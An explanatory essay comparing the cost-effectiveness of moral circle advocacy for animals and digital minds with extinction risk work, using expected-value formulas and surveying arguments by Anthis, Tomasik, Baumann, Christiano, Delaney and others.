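# Moral circle advocacy compared with extinction risk work: tractability and cost-effectiveness

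## What is being compared and how the comparison is made

Moral circle advocacy and extinction risk reduction are two ways of trying to improve the long-term future. Moral circle advocates want people, institutions and artificial intelligence (AI) systems to give weight to beings that now get little consideration, chiefly farmed animals and artificial minds that may one day exist. People who work on extinction risk want to lower the chance that humanity dies out, chiefly by making AI safe and strengthening biosecurity, the defence against dangerous pathogens. The two groups disagree about where an additional dollar or career would do more good.

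The disagreement arose within effective altruism, a research field and social movement whose members look for the most effective ways to help others and then devote money and careers to them. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries have applied its ideas. They try to be impartial, which means not helping a being less just because it is far away or unlike them. They rank problems because supporting one project often means not supporting another.

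Many of them are longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Their argument depends heavily on how many people could live in the future. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a deliberately crude version, in which 100 million more years would hold a million generations at one per century. The guide also compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if everyone who would have lived afterwards counts too.

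Longtermism can support work to make survival more likely or work to improve whatever future there is. Jacy Reese Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk Through Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, called the risks that these address "population risks" and "quality risks", and tentatively favoured work on quality risks. Anthis is a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral circles expand. The common term "existential risk" includes risks of both kinds, since it covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the future's value.

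### The work on each side

A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter for their own sake. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the image of an expanding circle in a 1981 book. Someone who thinks animals matter in this way but still eats them includes them in their moral circle, at least in attitude, while someone who gives up meat only because cruelty to animals might breed cruelty to people does not.

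Farm-animal campaigns are the most established kind of moral circle work. The Open Wing Alliance, for instance, has won more than 2,500 commitments from companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. These campaigns mostly aim to help animals soon. They count as longtermist only when their main aim is to affect the far future, say by establishing a norm that later generations might extend to other beings. Developing meat substitutes is a borderline case of moral circle work, because a cheap enough plant-based burger can spare animals without changing what anyone thinks of them.

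Research and advocacy for digital minds are much newer. A digital mind is an artificial system, such as an AI or a computer emulation of a brain, that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on the prospects for digital minds, defined more narrowly as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle, 20% that they will exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably over-represents people who already take the idea seriously. Most of the work so far is research on whether an AI system could be conscious, how anyone could tell, and what rights it should have. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* lists such research among the ways of avoiding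 grave moral errors in the far future.

Some work also aims to make AI systems give weight to animals. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and those goals need not include the welfare of any animal. In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Michael Dickens (2026) treats animal-inclusive alignment, which he calls "alignment-to-animals", as a separate project with its own costs. Peter Singer, Soenke Ziesche and their co-authors argue in *AI Alignment* that developers should build in a basic concern for animals where this costs little.

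*Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* (2026), by the advocacy group Anima International, describes the day-to-day work. The group's staff try to supply good training data about animals, lobby for animal welfare in AI regulation, and press companies over the documents that set out how a model should behave. They also favour benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. One example is *ANIMA*, from CaML and Sentient Futures, which grades a model's reasoning about animal welfare along 13 ethical dimensions.

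In extinction risk work, AI safety includes alignment research and efforts to keep control of unaligned systems. Biosecurity includes policy research and a good deal of hardware. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists stockpiles of protective equipment, bunkers and far-UVC lighting, which disinfects indoor air with ultraviolet light.

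The two sides overlap. Anthis warned against equating alignment with preventing extinction, because an unaligned AI might create huge numbers of sentient beings as a labour force, and an aligned one could faithfully carry out its designers' bad values. Spending on AI safety may therefore change both whether there is a future and how good that future is, which makes it harder to classify than spending on protective masks.

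### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems with a three-part framework that began at Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts it in quantitative form:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

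The three factors are scale, tractability (80,000 Hours prefers "solvability") and neglectedness. When they are multiplied together, the intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Suppose one field spends $10 million a year and another spends $1 billion. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for the small field and a 0.1% increase for the large one. If the two problems matter equally, and a given percentage increase would solve the same share of each, the money does 100 times as much good in the small field.

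That is a claim about marginal impact, the good done by the next dollar or worker, rather than the average good done by all the money and work so far. Mass immunisation of children is among the best uses of money ever, yet 80,000 Hours thinks it unlikely to be a top opportunity for a new donor, because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of spending buys about the same amount of progress. How fast they diminish in a field growing as quickly as AI safety is a separate question.

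A field's past successes therefore don't prove that it can use more money well, and neither does its neglect. Others may have stayed away because little can be done, and 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when people have neglected a field for bad reasons.

The way a problem is defined can also easily skew the framework's results, whether or not anyone intends it. By Anthis's figures, Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, and the charities it recommended had combined budgets of about $7.5 million in 2016, against an estimated $6.6 million for all AI alignment work, so neither field was clearly more neglected by that count. But if only groups with an explicit far-future aim qualify, Anthis knew of just one in effective altruism committed to expanding the moral circle, the Sentience Institute. Headcounts also depend on definitions. 80,000 Hours puts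 the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, while *Effective altruism in depth* gives a figure of a few thousand researchers for alignment alone.

### The two formulas

To compare the two kinds of work directly, one needs a common unit, and the usual choice is expected value: the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Forethought approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the expected value of the future if we survive. Extinction gets the value zero. The simplest useful version then splits surviving futures into good and bad:

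value of the future = P(survival) × [P(good) × value of good future + P(bad) × value of bad future]

P(good) and P(bad) are the chances that a surviving future turns out good or bad, and they add up to one. Extinction risk work raises P(survival). Moral circle work raises P(good) and lowers P(bad) by the same amount. Changing one factor while holding the other fixed gives the worth of a dollar on each side:

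extinction risk work = (fall in extinction probability per dollar) × (expected value of a surviving future)

moral circle work = P(survival) × (rise in P(good) per dollar) × (value of good future − value of bad future)

Extinction risk work preserves a future whose expected value is an average over the good and bad ways it could go if humanity survives. Moral circle work turns a bad future into a good one, so its value is the full difference between the two, but only if humanity survives.

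This example uses invented numbers. Survival is 90% likely, and a surviving future has a 0.7 probability of being good, with a value of 100, and a 0.3 probability of being bad, with a value of −20. The expected value of a surviving future is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64. Changing a surviving future from bad to good adds 100 + 20 = 120, so the expected gain from moral circle work that does this is 0.9 × 120 = 108, given the 90% chance of survival. The break-even ratio is 64 / 108, or 0.59. If $1 million of extinction risk work cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, $1 million of moral circle work does equally well if it raises the chance that a surviving future is good by 0.00059 percentage points.

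With everything else held fixed, the result depends heavily on how bad the bad future is:

| Value of bad future | Expected value of a surviving future | 0.9 × (good − bad) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 | 0.78 |
| −20 | 64 | 108 | 0.59 |
| −100 | 40 | 180 | 0.22 |
| −200 | 10 | 270 | 0.037 |
| −250 | −5 | 315 | none |

If the bad future is valued at −200, moral circle work breaks even when it shifts its probability less than a twenty-fifth as much per dollar as extinction risk work does. As the bad future gets worse, there is more to gain by avoiding it and less to gain by preventing extinction, because the future that is saved might be the bad one. Past about −233, the expected value of survival is negative, so on these numbers preventing extinction would do harm. The chance of survival matters much less. With the bad future back at −20, cutting that chance from 90%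 to 50% moves the break-even ratio only from 0.59 to 1.07.

Anthis also argued that extinction risk work makes the difference between nothing and whatever world comes to exist, while moral circle work could in principle make the difference between the worst futures and the best. If the worst is as bad as the best is good, the second range is twice as large, which Anthis considered a weak reason to prefer moral circle work. The −100 row has that symmetry, and a percentage point of P(good) there is worth 4.5 times as much as a percentage point of survival probability. The ratio is higher than two because the future that extinction risk work saves is worth 40 on average, not 100.

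Progress can also be measured as the share of a problem solved rather than in percentage points, and mixing the two units causes confusion. In the original example, eliminating all 10 points of extinction risk is worth 0.10 × 64 = 6.4, while eliminating the whole problem of bad futures is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 120 = 32.4. A one-point increase in P(good) is worth 1.7 times as much as a one-point increase in the chance of survival, but solving 1% of the bad-futures problem is worth five times as much as solving 1% of the extinction problem. Forethought's illustrative numbers, with survival at 80% and the future at 10% of its potential, give a similar gap. Improving the future is worth 8 times as much as improving survival when measured by percentage points, and 36 times as much when measured by share of the problem. Either unit works, provided that the estimate of what a dollar achieves uses the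 same one.

The formulas also treat the chance of survival and the quality of the future as independent, which they may not be. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world reaches 19% of its potential and has a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 1% and 38% for the badly run world. If someone's work averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one. The future they saved is then worth an expected 1.9% of potential, rather than the overall average of 10%, so survival work in this example does about a fifth of the good that the simple formula implies. Forethought also gives an example in which the correlation runs the other way, but considers it weaker.

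### Which inputs are ethical and which are empirical

The values assigned to the good and bad futures are largely ethical judgments. They depend on which minds count, how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering, and whether creating new happy lives is good. Someone who thinks creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones is not good would value the good future at 0. If the bad future is valued at −20, the expected value of survival is then −6. This removes the far-future case for preventing extinction, but not the case based on the interests of people alive today.

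No experiment will settle those questions, and their answers can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Dickens, one of the few people to have built a numerical model of it, says the model's biggest uncertainty is how bad the bad outcome would be. By default, the model treats a future that is bad for animals as between a hundredth and a tenth as bad as a good future is good, but Dickens accepts that someone could reasonably choose a figure of 100 times or more.

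P(good) depends partly on an empirical question, what future societies will do with animals and digital minds, and partly on a non-empirical one, where to draw the line between good and bad. Expert opinion offers limited help so far, because the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds will be positive on balance, though they leaned slightly towards yes.

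The remaining inputs, the chance of survival and how much a dollar changes each probability, are empirical. For moral circle work, the effect of a dollar depends on several steps. The money has to change attitudes or policies now, the change has to last, concern for animals has to carry over to digital minds (unless the work targets digital minds directly), and the change has to reach whoever makes the later decisions. Campaign records, attitude surveys and psychological experiments can each test one of these steps. Anthis wrote in 2018 that the crucial factors came down mostly to speculation and intuition, and that is still close to true of how long a change in values lasts.

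In extinction risk work, researchers can test whether an alignment method works on present models or whether a lamp kills viruses in a room. They cannot observe the extinctions that such work prevents, so they must use judgement to estimate from these results how much the probability of extinction falls per dollar spent.

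## The case for putting moral circle work first

In 2013 Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, made an early cost-effectiveness case for changing values rather than preventing extinction in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In its main example, a utilitarian wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find that idea pointless or even dystopian. But almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, and governments will spend billions on avoiding it whatever a few utilitarians do. Tomasik concludes that the utilitarian has more leverage in winning converts than in working to prevent extinction.

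The argument is easy to put in symbols. N people will compete to shape the future, and U of them want utilitronium. P is the chance that humans survive and colonise space. Tomasik values a universe full of utilitronium at 1 and any other universe, empty or not, at roughly 0. If each competitor has an equal chance of deciding, the expected value of the future is P × U/N. Extinction risk work raises P by X%, and advocacy raises U by Y%, so their benefits are:

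extinction risk work = X% × P × U/N

advocacy = Y% × P × U/N

The comparison depends on how X compares with Y. Tomasik thought an extinction risk organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1, while a similar organisation promoting utilitronium could plausibly achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10.

That advantage shrinks as a value becomes popular, since 50,000 recruits add only 0.1% to a movement of 50 million. It also shrinks if futures without that value are worth something, because extinction risk work saves those too. If they are worth E, advocacy must achieve a proportional change 1 + E/(U/N) times as large to match extinction risk work, where U is the number of supporters and N is the population. With 5,000 supporters among 500 million people and an E of 0.0001, the multiplier is 11, and Tomasik thought such a small movement could easily achieve that.

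The most demanding assumption, stated in a footnote, is that U/N is the supporters' share in the far future rather than today. If an organisation enlarges its movement by 10% but only a hundredth of that gain lasts, Y is 0.1 and the advantage disappears.

Moral circle work also fits the argument less well than utilitronium does, since many people already have some concern for animals and its supporters are not a tiny minority. If the bad future has a value of 0, the break-even ratio from the earlier formulas is P(good) / P(survival). With a 90% chance of survival, the ratio is 0.78 for someone who gives a good future a 70% chance and 0.011 for someone who gives it a 1% chance. Tomasik's leverage is therefore large only for people who expect the future to contain very little of what they value.

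Tomasik later added a note withdrawing part of the essay because he had come to accept the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that groups with different values do better by compromising than by competing. In the note, he still endorsed using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they care about.

### A future worth close to nothing

Anthis's case in the 2018 essay was specifically for animals and digital minds. Gregory Lewis, who did not necessarily agree with the essay, had promised the Sentience Institute $1,000 if it was published.

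The argument starts from Anthis's view that the far future has an expected value close to zero, because very good and very bad futures are both possible and roughly offset each other. Anthis called the belief that the future will be very good "a tragically unexamined assumption" among effective altruists. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) judged more mildly that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive".

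The pessimism comes from how the powerful have treated the weak. Future rulers might use sentient minds as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment, or threaten to torture minds that a rival cares about. Rulers might even benefit from making workers suffer, because evolution on Earth suggests that punishment can motivate more strongly than reward. Anthis doesn't expect factory farming to last into the far future, since animals are an inefficient way to make food, but worries about similar systems that are more efficient. Anthis thinks our descendants are more likely to devote resources to maximising happiness than to maximising suffering, but also that a given amount of energy could produce far more disvalue than value.

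Small or strange minds are the most likely to be left out of the moral circle, while charismatic animals such as elephants and chimpanzees will probably do well. Anthis's example is a sophisticated, sentient program that mines asteroids but has no facial expressions to arouse sympathy. Anthis gives a 5–30% chance that the moral circle will never reach all sentient beings, but calls this a very intuitive estimate that the essay does not try to justify.

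So Anthis expects moral progress to continue but still puts the future's value near zero, which is consistent only if failures are extremely bad. If a good future is worth 100 and the chance of failure is 30%, as before, the average is zero when failure is worth about −233. If the chance is 5%, failure has to be worth −1,900. Even this calculation favors the argument, because a future that neglects some minds might still be good overall.

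When the expected value of the future is near zero, the comparison strongly favours moral circle work but is unstable. In the earlier example, where a bad future is worth −200, raising the chance of a good future from 70% to 80% quadruples the break-even ratio, from 0.037 to 0.148. Two people with slightly different forecasts can therefore disagree a great deal about how effective moral circle work must be to break even.

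Anthis put little weight on the twofold difference in the range of outcomes, because estimates in this field often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Anthis also guessed that moral circle work matters in somewhat more futures than alignment does, including those in which AI develops slowly enough that making it safe is easy, or never arrives. That last possibility is much less plausible now than it was in 2018. Moral circle work might achieve nothing if an AI ends up with a goal unrelated to human values, for instance through a programming error.

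### Keeping options open

80,000 Hours argued that people who are unsure whether the future will be good should still want civilisation to survive, because later generations will have more time to study whether it should expand, stay the same size or shrink. Extinction would prevent them from making that decision.

Anthis replied that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones. Leaving a decision to future people is worthwhile only if they are likely to study the question and act well on what they find, which a pessimist doubts. Anthis allowed an exception for someone who trusts our descendants' judgement but expects forces beyond their control, such as aliens or evolutionary pressures, to make the future bad. The option to stop would then have real value, though Anthis thought few people would settle on that view.

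*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* develops the same reply. People in a dystopia would be the least likely to be able or motivated to reflect together and decide to end it, because a society that could do that would probably not have become a dystopia. Some defenders of extinction risk work accept much of this. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also concludes that the option value is small.

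The reply counters the idea that uncertainty alone is a reason to favour survival. It gives no reason to think the future will be bad, so anyone who expects a moderately good future still has the ordinary case for preventing extinction.

### Neglect, and a concession about tractability

The other main reason for Anthis's ranking is that moral circle work is neglected. As the 2016 budgets showed, that is true only if one leaves out groups without a far-future aim. Anthis's reason for expecting the neglect to last depends less on definitions. Anthis argues that people who care nothing for digital minds still don't want to die, so self-interest will bring AI alignment money and talent that moral circle work won't get.

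In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, one participant suggested that wide support makes extinction risk work more tractable and leaves work on values more neglected. The philosopher William MacAskill agreed with that framing and cited Americans' willingness to pay to reduce their risk of death, which the US government estimates at around $10 million per statistical life. At that rate, 340 million people would together pay about $3.4 trillion to cut their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points.

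Governments spend nowhere near that much on preventing extinction, which weakens the claim that self-interest will ensure the work gets done. Tomasik answered that much relevant work goes under other names, such as biosecurity and nuclear non-proliferation, and that governments will spend more once smaller catastrophes have frightened them. The second answer is a prediction, and it helps only if smaller catastrophes come before one that causes extinction.

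Anthis also thought a careful newcomer could do unusually well in advocacy, because the average advocate is less rigorous than the average technical researcher and few people had studied which methods work. The essay gives no data comparing the rigor of the two groups. The lack of good research might also mean that advocates get little feedback on what works, which would hinder a careful newcomer just as much.

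Anthis considered the most compelling counterargument to be that technical research is probably easier than social change. Alignment researchers had a much better record in 2018. They had produced a substantial technical literature, while the Sentience Institute, then about a year old, had finished four projects, including a study of the British antislavery movement. Anthis attributed most of that difference to money. Alignment also had an established career path and contacts with AI developers, so an additional researcher could be useful quickly. And once alignment is solved, it might stay solved, whereas a society can reverse its moral progress unless something fixes its values in place.

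Anthis guessed that alignment is "a little more tractable" overall than moral circle work, leaving aside what people might learn by trying a neglected approach. The case for moral circle work therefore depends on its neglect and the low value of survival outweighing that difference. If social change turned out to be a hundred times harder than alignment, the neglect Anthis described would probably not make up for it.

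Because so much depends on intuition, Anthis paid a lot of attention to bias. People who eat meat, enjoy science fiction or like the idea of saving the world may lean towards alignment, while vegans and admirers of social movements may lean the other way. Anthis originally favoured alignment but changed sides after considering the influence of speciesism (discrimination by species) and of a wish to agree with friends in effective altruism. Such lists can help readers examine their own views, but they don't show which group is more biased.

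### Versions that need less pessimism

Someone who rejects Anthis's forecast can still put moral circle work first. Suppose that survival is 90% likely, that a surviving future has a 90% chance of being good, and that a bad future has zero value. The break-even ratio is then 1. An optimist should therefore prefer moral circle work if a dollar spent on it raises P(good) by more percentage points than a dollar spent on extinction risk work raises the chance of survival. This could be true if moral circle work is very neglected. Pessimism lowers the ratio that moral circle work has to reach, but the argument from neglect doesn't depend on it.

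A thought experiment in *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) relies on a judgment about ethics instead of a gloomy forecast. In it, you can create a world with a 99% chance of lives better than any human has ever had and a 1% chance of lives worse than any human has ever had. Some people would refuse after vividly picturing the bad outcome. Refusing makes sense in expected value terms only if the bad world is at least 99 times as bad as the good one is good. Anthis and Paez ask how many days of bliss would make up for a day of constant torture, and suggest that anyone who thinks 100 would not be enough should probably refuse. They add that people who disagree should still be somewhat less optimistic, because the view that suffering weighs more than happiness might be correct.

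Their ethical case for a wider moral circle assumes much less, only that all sentient beings matter to some extent and that people now disregard some of them. Many moral theories are compatible with both premises, including those on which humans matter more than other animals. But it follows only that widening the circle is good, not that it is a better use of money than preventing extinction.

In *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (2020), Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that humans hold all the political power but are far outnumbered by other sentient beings, so a good outcome for everyone depends on how much the powerful care about the rest. This makes moral circle work a "plausible" priority for longtermists, though Baumann doesn't say it is the best one. That would also depend on how tractable and lasting social change is, and on what the alternatives can achieve.

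Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) gives a reason to choose advocacy even without knowing what the future will be like. Technical work on AI risk may depend on fairly detailed predictions about the technology, while advocacy helps as long as it gives more people better values, those people act better as a result, and human values keep some influence. New supporters can also work on whatever proves important later, so advocacy could help even if society's values eventually drift back to where they were.

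Baumann adds that even slight concern may achieve a lot. Most people care only slightly about farmed animals, yet societies stun animals before slaughter and have basic welfare laws, which prevent much suffering. If digital minds are similar, persuading a minority might secure a large part of the benefit. But this is also a reason not to prioritize advocacy, because slight concern is easier to reach without special effort. Baumann was "fairly agnostic" between advocacy and direct work on technology, and suggested combining them by influencing the values of the people who build the technology.

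In *Longtermism and Animals* (2025), Browning and Veit argue that animals are so numerous that longtermists can't leave them out of their calculations unless animals count for extremely little. They estimate that there are more than 100,000 vertebrates for every human. About 10^15 aquatic vertebrates are alive now, which is close to a common low estimate of the number of people who will live in the future. Browning and Veit recommend looking for "attractor states", conditions that tend to persist once the world enters them, and think a lasting change in attitudes towards animals could be one.

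The number of animals today doesn't determine how many there will be in the far future. Browning and Veit acknowledge that people might settle other planets without taking animals, though settlers might farm them or build ecosystems in which they multiply. They conclude only that longtermists should give animals much more weight, and they accept that the calculations may still favour work that benefits humans in some or even most cases. O'Brien (2024) goes somewhat further in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, arguing that animals should be a central concern. Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, finds merit in the core of O'Brien's argument but criticises other parts. Neither position puts animals ahead of preventing extinction.

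Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also takes a mixed position, though its argument doesn't start from animals. It recommends both reducing existential risk and trying to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become fixed this century.

These writers want more than extra funding for existing animal charities. Anthis and Paez favour campaigns likely to set lasting precedents, such as legal personhood for animals, and want the people who control advanced AI to consider all sentient beings. They think concern for farmed animals may lead people to care about artificial minds, a psychological claim that needs its own evidence. Baumann would accept somewhat slower progress to avoid a backlash, since winning a welfare reform in 2025 rather than 2030 matters little over the long term unless it has further effects. Baumann also wants campaigners to oppose speciesism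 in general rather than only promote veganism, so that the movement can later include insects, wild animals and digital minds.

### Whether concern will widen anyway

All these versions face the objection that moral circles will keep growing as societies become richer and wiser. Advocates would then be spending money on something that would happen anyway, while no comparable trend guarantees humanity's survival.

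Tomasik doubted that wisdom has this effect. He argued that competition favours intelligence because organisms have to understand the world to survive, but that nothing similar pushes them towards any particular moral view. "Values are fleeting like the wind," he wrote, citing changes in fashion, art and theology. Baumann is less dismissive of moral reflection, but thinks nobody can be confident that it will shape the future more than economic pressure or selfishness will.

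Greater wealth has so far been bad for farmed animals in at least one respect. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) point out that the human population and consumption of animal products per person have grown in recent decades, even as the proportion of vegans has risen. Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people report from the one implied by their behaviour. The reported circle seems to be widening in some societies, but the implied circle has narrowed if we count the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms.

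Browning and Veit read the same history more hopefully. They attribute the worsening conditions to population growth and the spread of intensive farming, and argue that animals would be even worse off if attitudes had not improved. They cite bans on veal crates, sow stalls and battery cages as evidence. Their argument is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened if attitudes had stayed the same.

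History also offers some evidence that moral campaigns can bring about change that economic interests alone would not. Anthis and Paez cite research showing that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament abolished it in 1807, which suggests that campaigning led to abolition. Several leading abolitionists, including William Wilberforce, also helped found early animal protection societies. But one successful movement can't show how often such campaigns work, and people who supported both causes may have been unusually compassionate to begin with.

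Horta and Rozas call the objection "self-defeating" because, if moral progress depends on people promoting concern for animals, expecting progress is no reason to stop. This is a good reply to the view that all advocacy is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a donor's next dollar would make a difference, since progress could depend on advocacy as a whole without depending on that donor's contribution.

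The two sides disagree less about the direction of change than the objection suggests. Anthis expects the circle to keep widening, and Anthis and Paez think groups such as women or children are unlikely to lose the standing they have gained. They worry that expansion will stall before it reaches beings very unlike humans, whose sentience people might not recognise. Past progress among humans, and towards dogs or elephants, is weak evidence about whether the circle will widen that far.

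If the moral circle will eventually expand to include everyone, advocacy can only make that happen sooner. Browning and Veit would still count that as a large gain, because intensive farming involves so many animals each year. But a gain of a few years is small compared with a future lasting millions of years, and for a longtermist it would rarely compete with preventing extinction. Anthis and Paez agree that changing the direction of moral change may do much more good than speeding it up. They see an exception if advanced AI takes over most decisions and fixes whatever values people hold at the time. If concern for digital minds would otherwise have become common ten years after that point, it might never take hold, so bringing it forward by ten years would change the entire future.

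## The case for putting extinction risk work first

The simplest reason to put extinction risk work first is that extinction is permanent, while a civilisation that survives with bad values might still improve them as it learns more. Countries that once grew rich from slavery later abolished it, and a society that now runs factory farms could close them.

The case for putting extinction risk work first is stronger the more often bad futures correct themselves, because correction makes survival more valuable and leaves moral circle advocates less to do. In the earlier example, where a bad future is worth −100, the break-even ratio is 0.22. If half of bad futures eventually turn good without help from today's advocates, a future that starts badly is worth 0 on average, and the ratio rises to 0.78. If nine out of ten turn good, the ratio is 5.2, so to break even, moral circle work has to shift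 the probability it targets more than five times as far per dollar as extinction risk work does.

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), Paul Christiano expected people to reach good values in the long run by reflecting on them. He expected those values to converge because "the space of all human values is not very broad". Anthis replied that Christiano had not specifically considered concern for all sentient beings. People have a practical reason to develop values that help them cooperate, but they have no such reason to care about a mind too weak to return a favour.

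Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also argues against expecting people to converge on doing what is best, even under reasonably good conditions. It rejects two grounds for expecting this, which are how much people already agree and how much moral progress they have made.

Some mistakes may also become permanent. Anthis listed several ways this could happen: AI designers might fix a system's values, colonising spacecraft might travel too fast for anyone to update their instructions, or society might become too dispersed for social movements to work. If so, extinction is not the only irreversible outcome, and the case for putting extinction risk work first depends on comparing the probabilities of different irreversible outcomes.

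How much of this case a pessimist can accept depends on why they expect a bad future. Someone who thinks people won't know which machines can suffer should welcome more time for research, but someone who thinks the powerful will know and not care has little reason to. This second concern was the core of Anthis's reply about keeping options open. Anthis did mention one reason to trust future decision-makers more. If most of the extinction risk falls in the next few years, many of those making decisions afterwards will be people alive today, perhaps including some who worked to reduce the risk.

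### Leaving digital minds until later

A more specific version of this argument concerns digital minds. In July 2024 the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held an AI Welfare Debate Week on whether AI welfare should be a priority. The organisers defined a priority as receiving at least 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and funding. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy and governance, argued that work on AI welfare could wait.

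Stein-Perlman argued that if humanity becomes safe from existential risks and sends self-replicating probes to other stars, the resulting civilisation could be worth more than 10^60 happy human lives. He estimated that the suffering of AI systems in the near term would matter less than 10^20 such lives. So for a longtermist, work on AI welfare now matters only if it affects the far future. Stein-Perlman thought such an effect very unlikely, because training and running today's models has little in common with whatever might cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and because there would be plenty of time for research before anyone had to set the probes' goals. On this view, ordinary AI safety work is the best way to help digital minds in the long term.

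In *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, Oscar Delaney (2026) sets out a fuller case for waiting, then criticises it. Human philosophers find consciousness notoriously hard to study. AI systems that surpass humans in philosophy, neuroscience and the study of AI's inner workings could do the equivalent of millions of years of research in a few months or years, and they would have many more kinds of possibly conscious AI to examine. Some people may also upload their minds to computers. These emulated people could outnumber biological ones and would presumably care about each other, though Delaney notes that they might see other digital minds as alien competitors.

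The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nothing important will become fixed too early, which Stein-Perlman later marked as the questionable step. If alignment succeeds but leaves a few people in control of obedient AI systems that hold all the military power, those people might settle the future without considering whether AI systems can suffer. Stein-Perlman replied that this would be "very weird", since they would have to be in a great hurry or make the wrong choice despite having superintelligent advisers. But advisers that give only the help they are asked for can't do much if nobody asks them what would be right. Hurry is also plausible if rival powers are racing to claim resources in space.

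Delaney thinks early lock-in is reasonably likely, and so is the opposite case, in which no group ever gains control and many groups colonise space with whatever values they started with. Delaney concludes that the prospect of a wise period of reflection makes present work on AI welfare a few times less valuable, rather than thousands of times less.

That is still a large discount. In Delaney's illustrative values, a future with good reflection is worth 100 and one without it perhaps 5. If the two are equally likely, raising the chance of good reflection from 50% to 50.5% adds 0.005 × 95 = 0.475. Making futures without it 1% better adds only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a nineteenth as much. But Delaney also warns that space colonisation without sound policies on AI welfare could be very bad. If futures without good reflection are worth −100 instead of 5, the same shift in probability adds 1, while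 making them 1% less bad adds 0.5. A pessimist can therefore agree that promoting good reflection is more valuable and still see a strong case for preparing for its absence.

Advanced AI might not settle the matter. A reader of Delaney's post objected that an AI would still have to choose between theories of consciousness and welfare, or divide its confidence among them, and that people could reasonably reject its choice. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that humans give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. That would help with rulers who never ask for moral advice, but only if they agreed to hand over their power.

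The debate week also included a historical argument against waiting. A commenter on *Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications*, a post by a forum user called JWS, wished that campaigners had opposed intensive animal farming in the 1930s, before it spread. JWS wasn't persuaded that AI welfare might offer a similar opportunity, and compared the idea to warning in 2008 that the CERN particle collider might create a black hole. A possible catastrophe doesn't show that anyone can do something useful about it yet. JWS was happy for a few researchers to work on AI welfare, but not for the movement to commit 5% of its resources to it.

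Delaney recommends postponing most of the hard technical and philosophical research while working now on strategy, modest policies and building the field. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest against research on machine consciousness, which makes up much of the existing work on digital minds. It is weaker against efforts to influence what AI developers and politicians value, because those efforts matter most in futures where nobody reflects carefully.

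### Competing over values

Christiano's other objection applies even if survivors aren't wise. He thought that deliberately changing society's long-term values was probably not a reasonable goal, because it would not be especially desirable even if it were possible. In Baumann's summary of the reasoning, a group that spreads its values prompts others to spread opposing ones, and the efforts cancel out. If two groups each spend $1 million persuading the public in opposite directions and end up where they started, both would have done better to spend the money on something they both want, such as preventing a pandemic.

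In a passage quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*, Christiano is glad to work on a cause that most people believe is good, because that makes it easier to win approval and recruit help. Christiano expected this effect to be large, since altruists achieve much of what they do through everyone else's support.

People who disagree about ethics can also make deals. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to anti-poverty charities. Both think the bargain is worthwhile, though neither has changed the other's mind. If future groups can bargain as easily, a minority that cares about digital minds might secure decent treatment for them without asking much of anyone else, and converting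 the majority would then add little.

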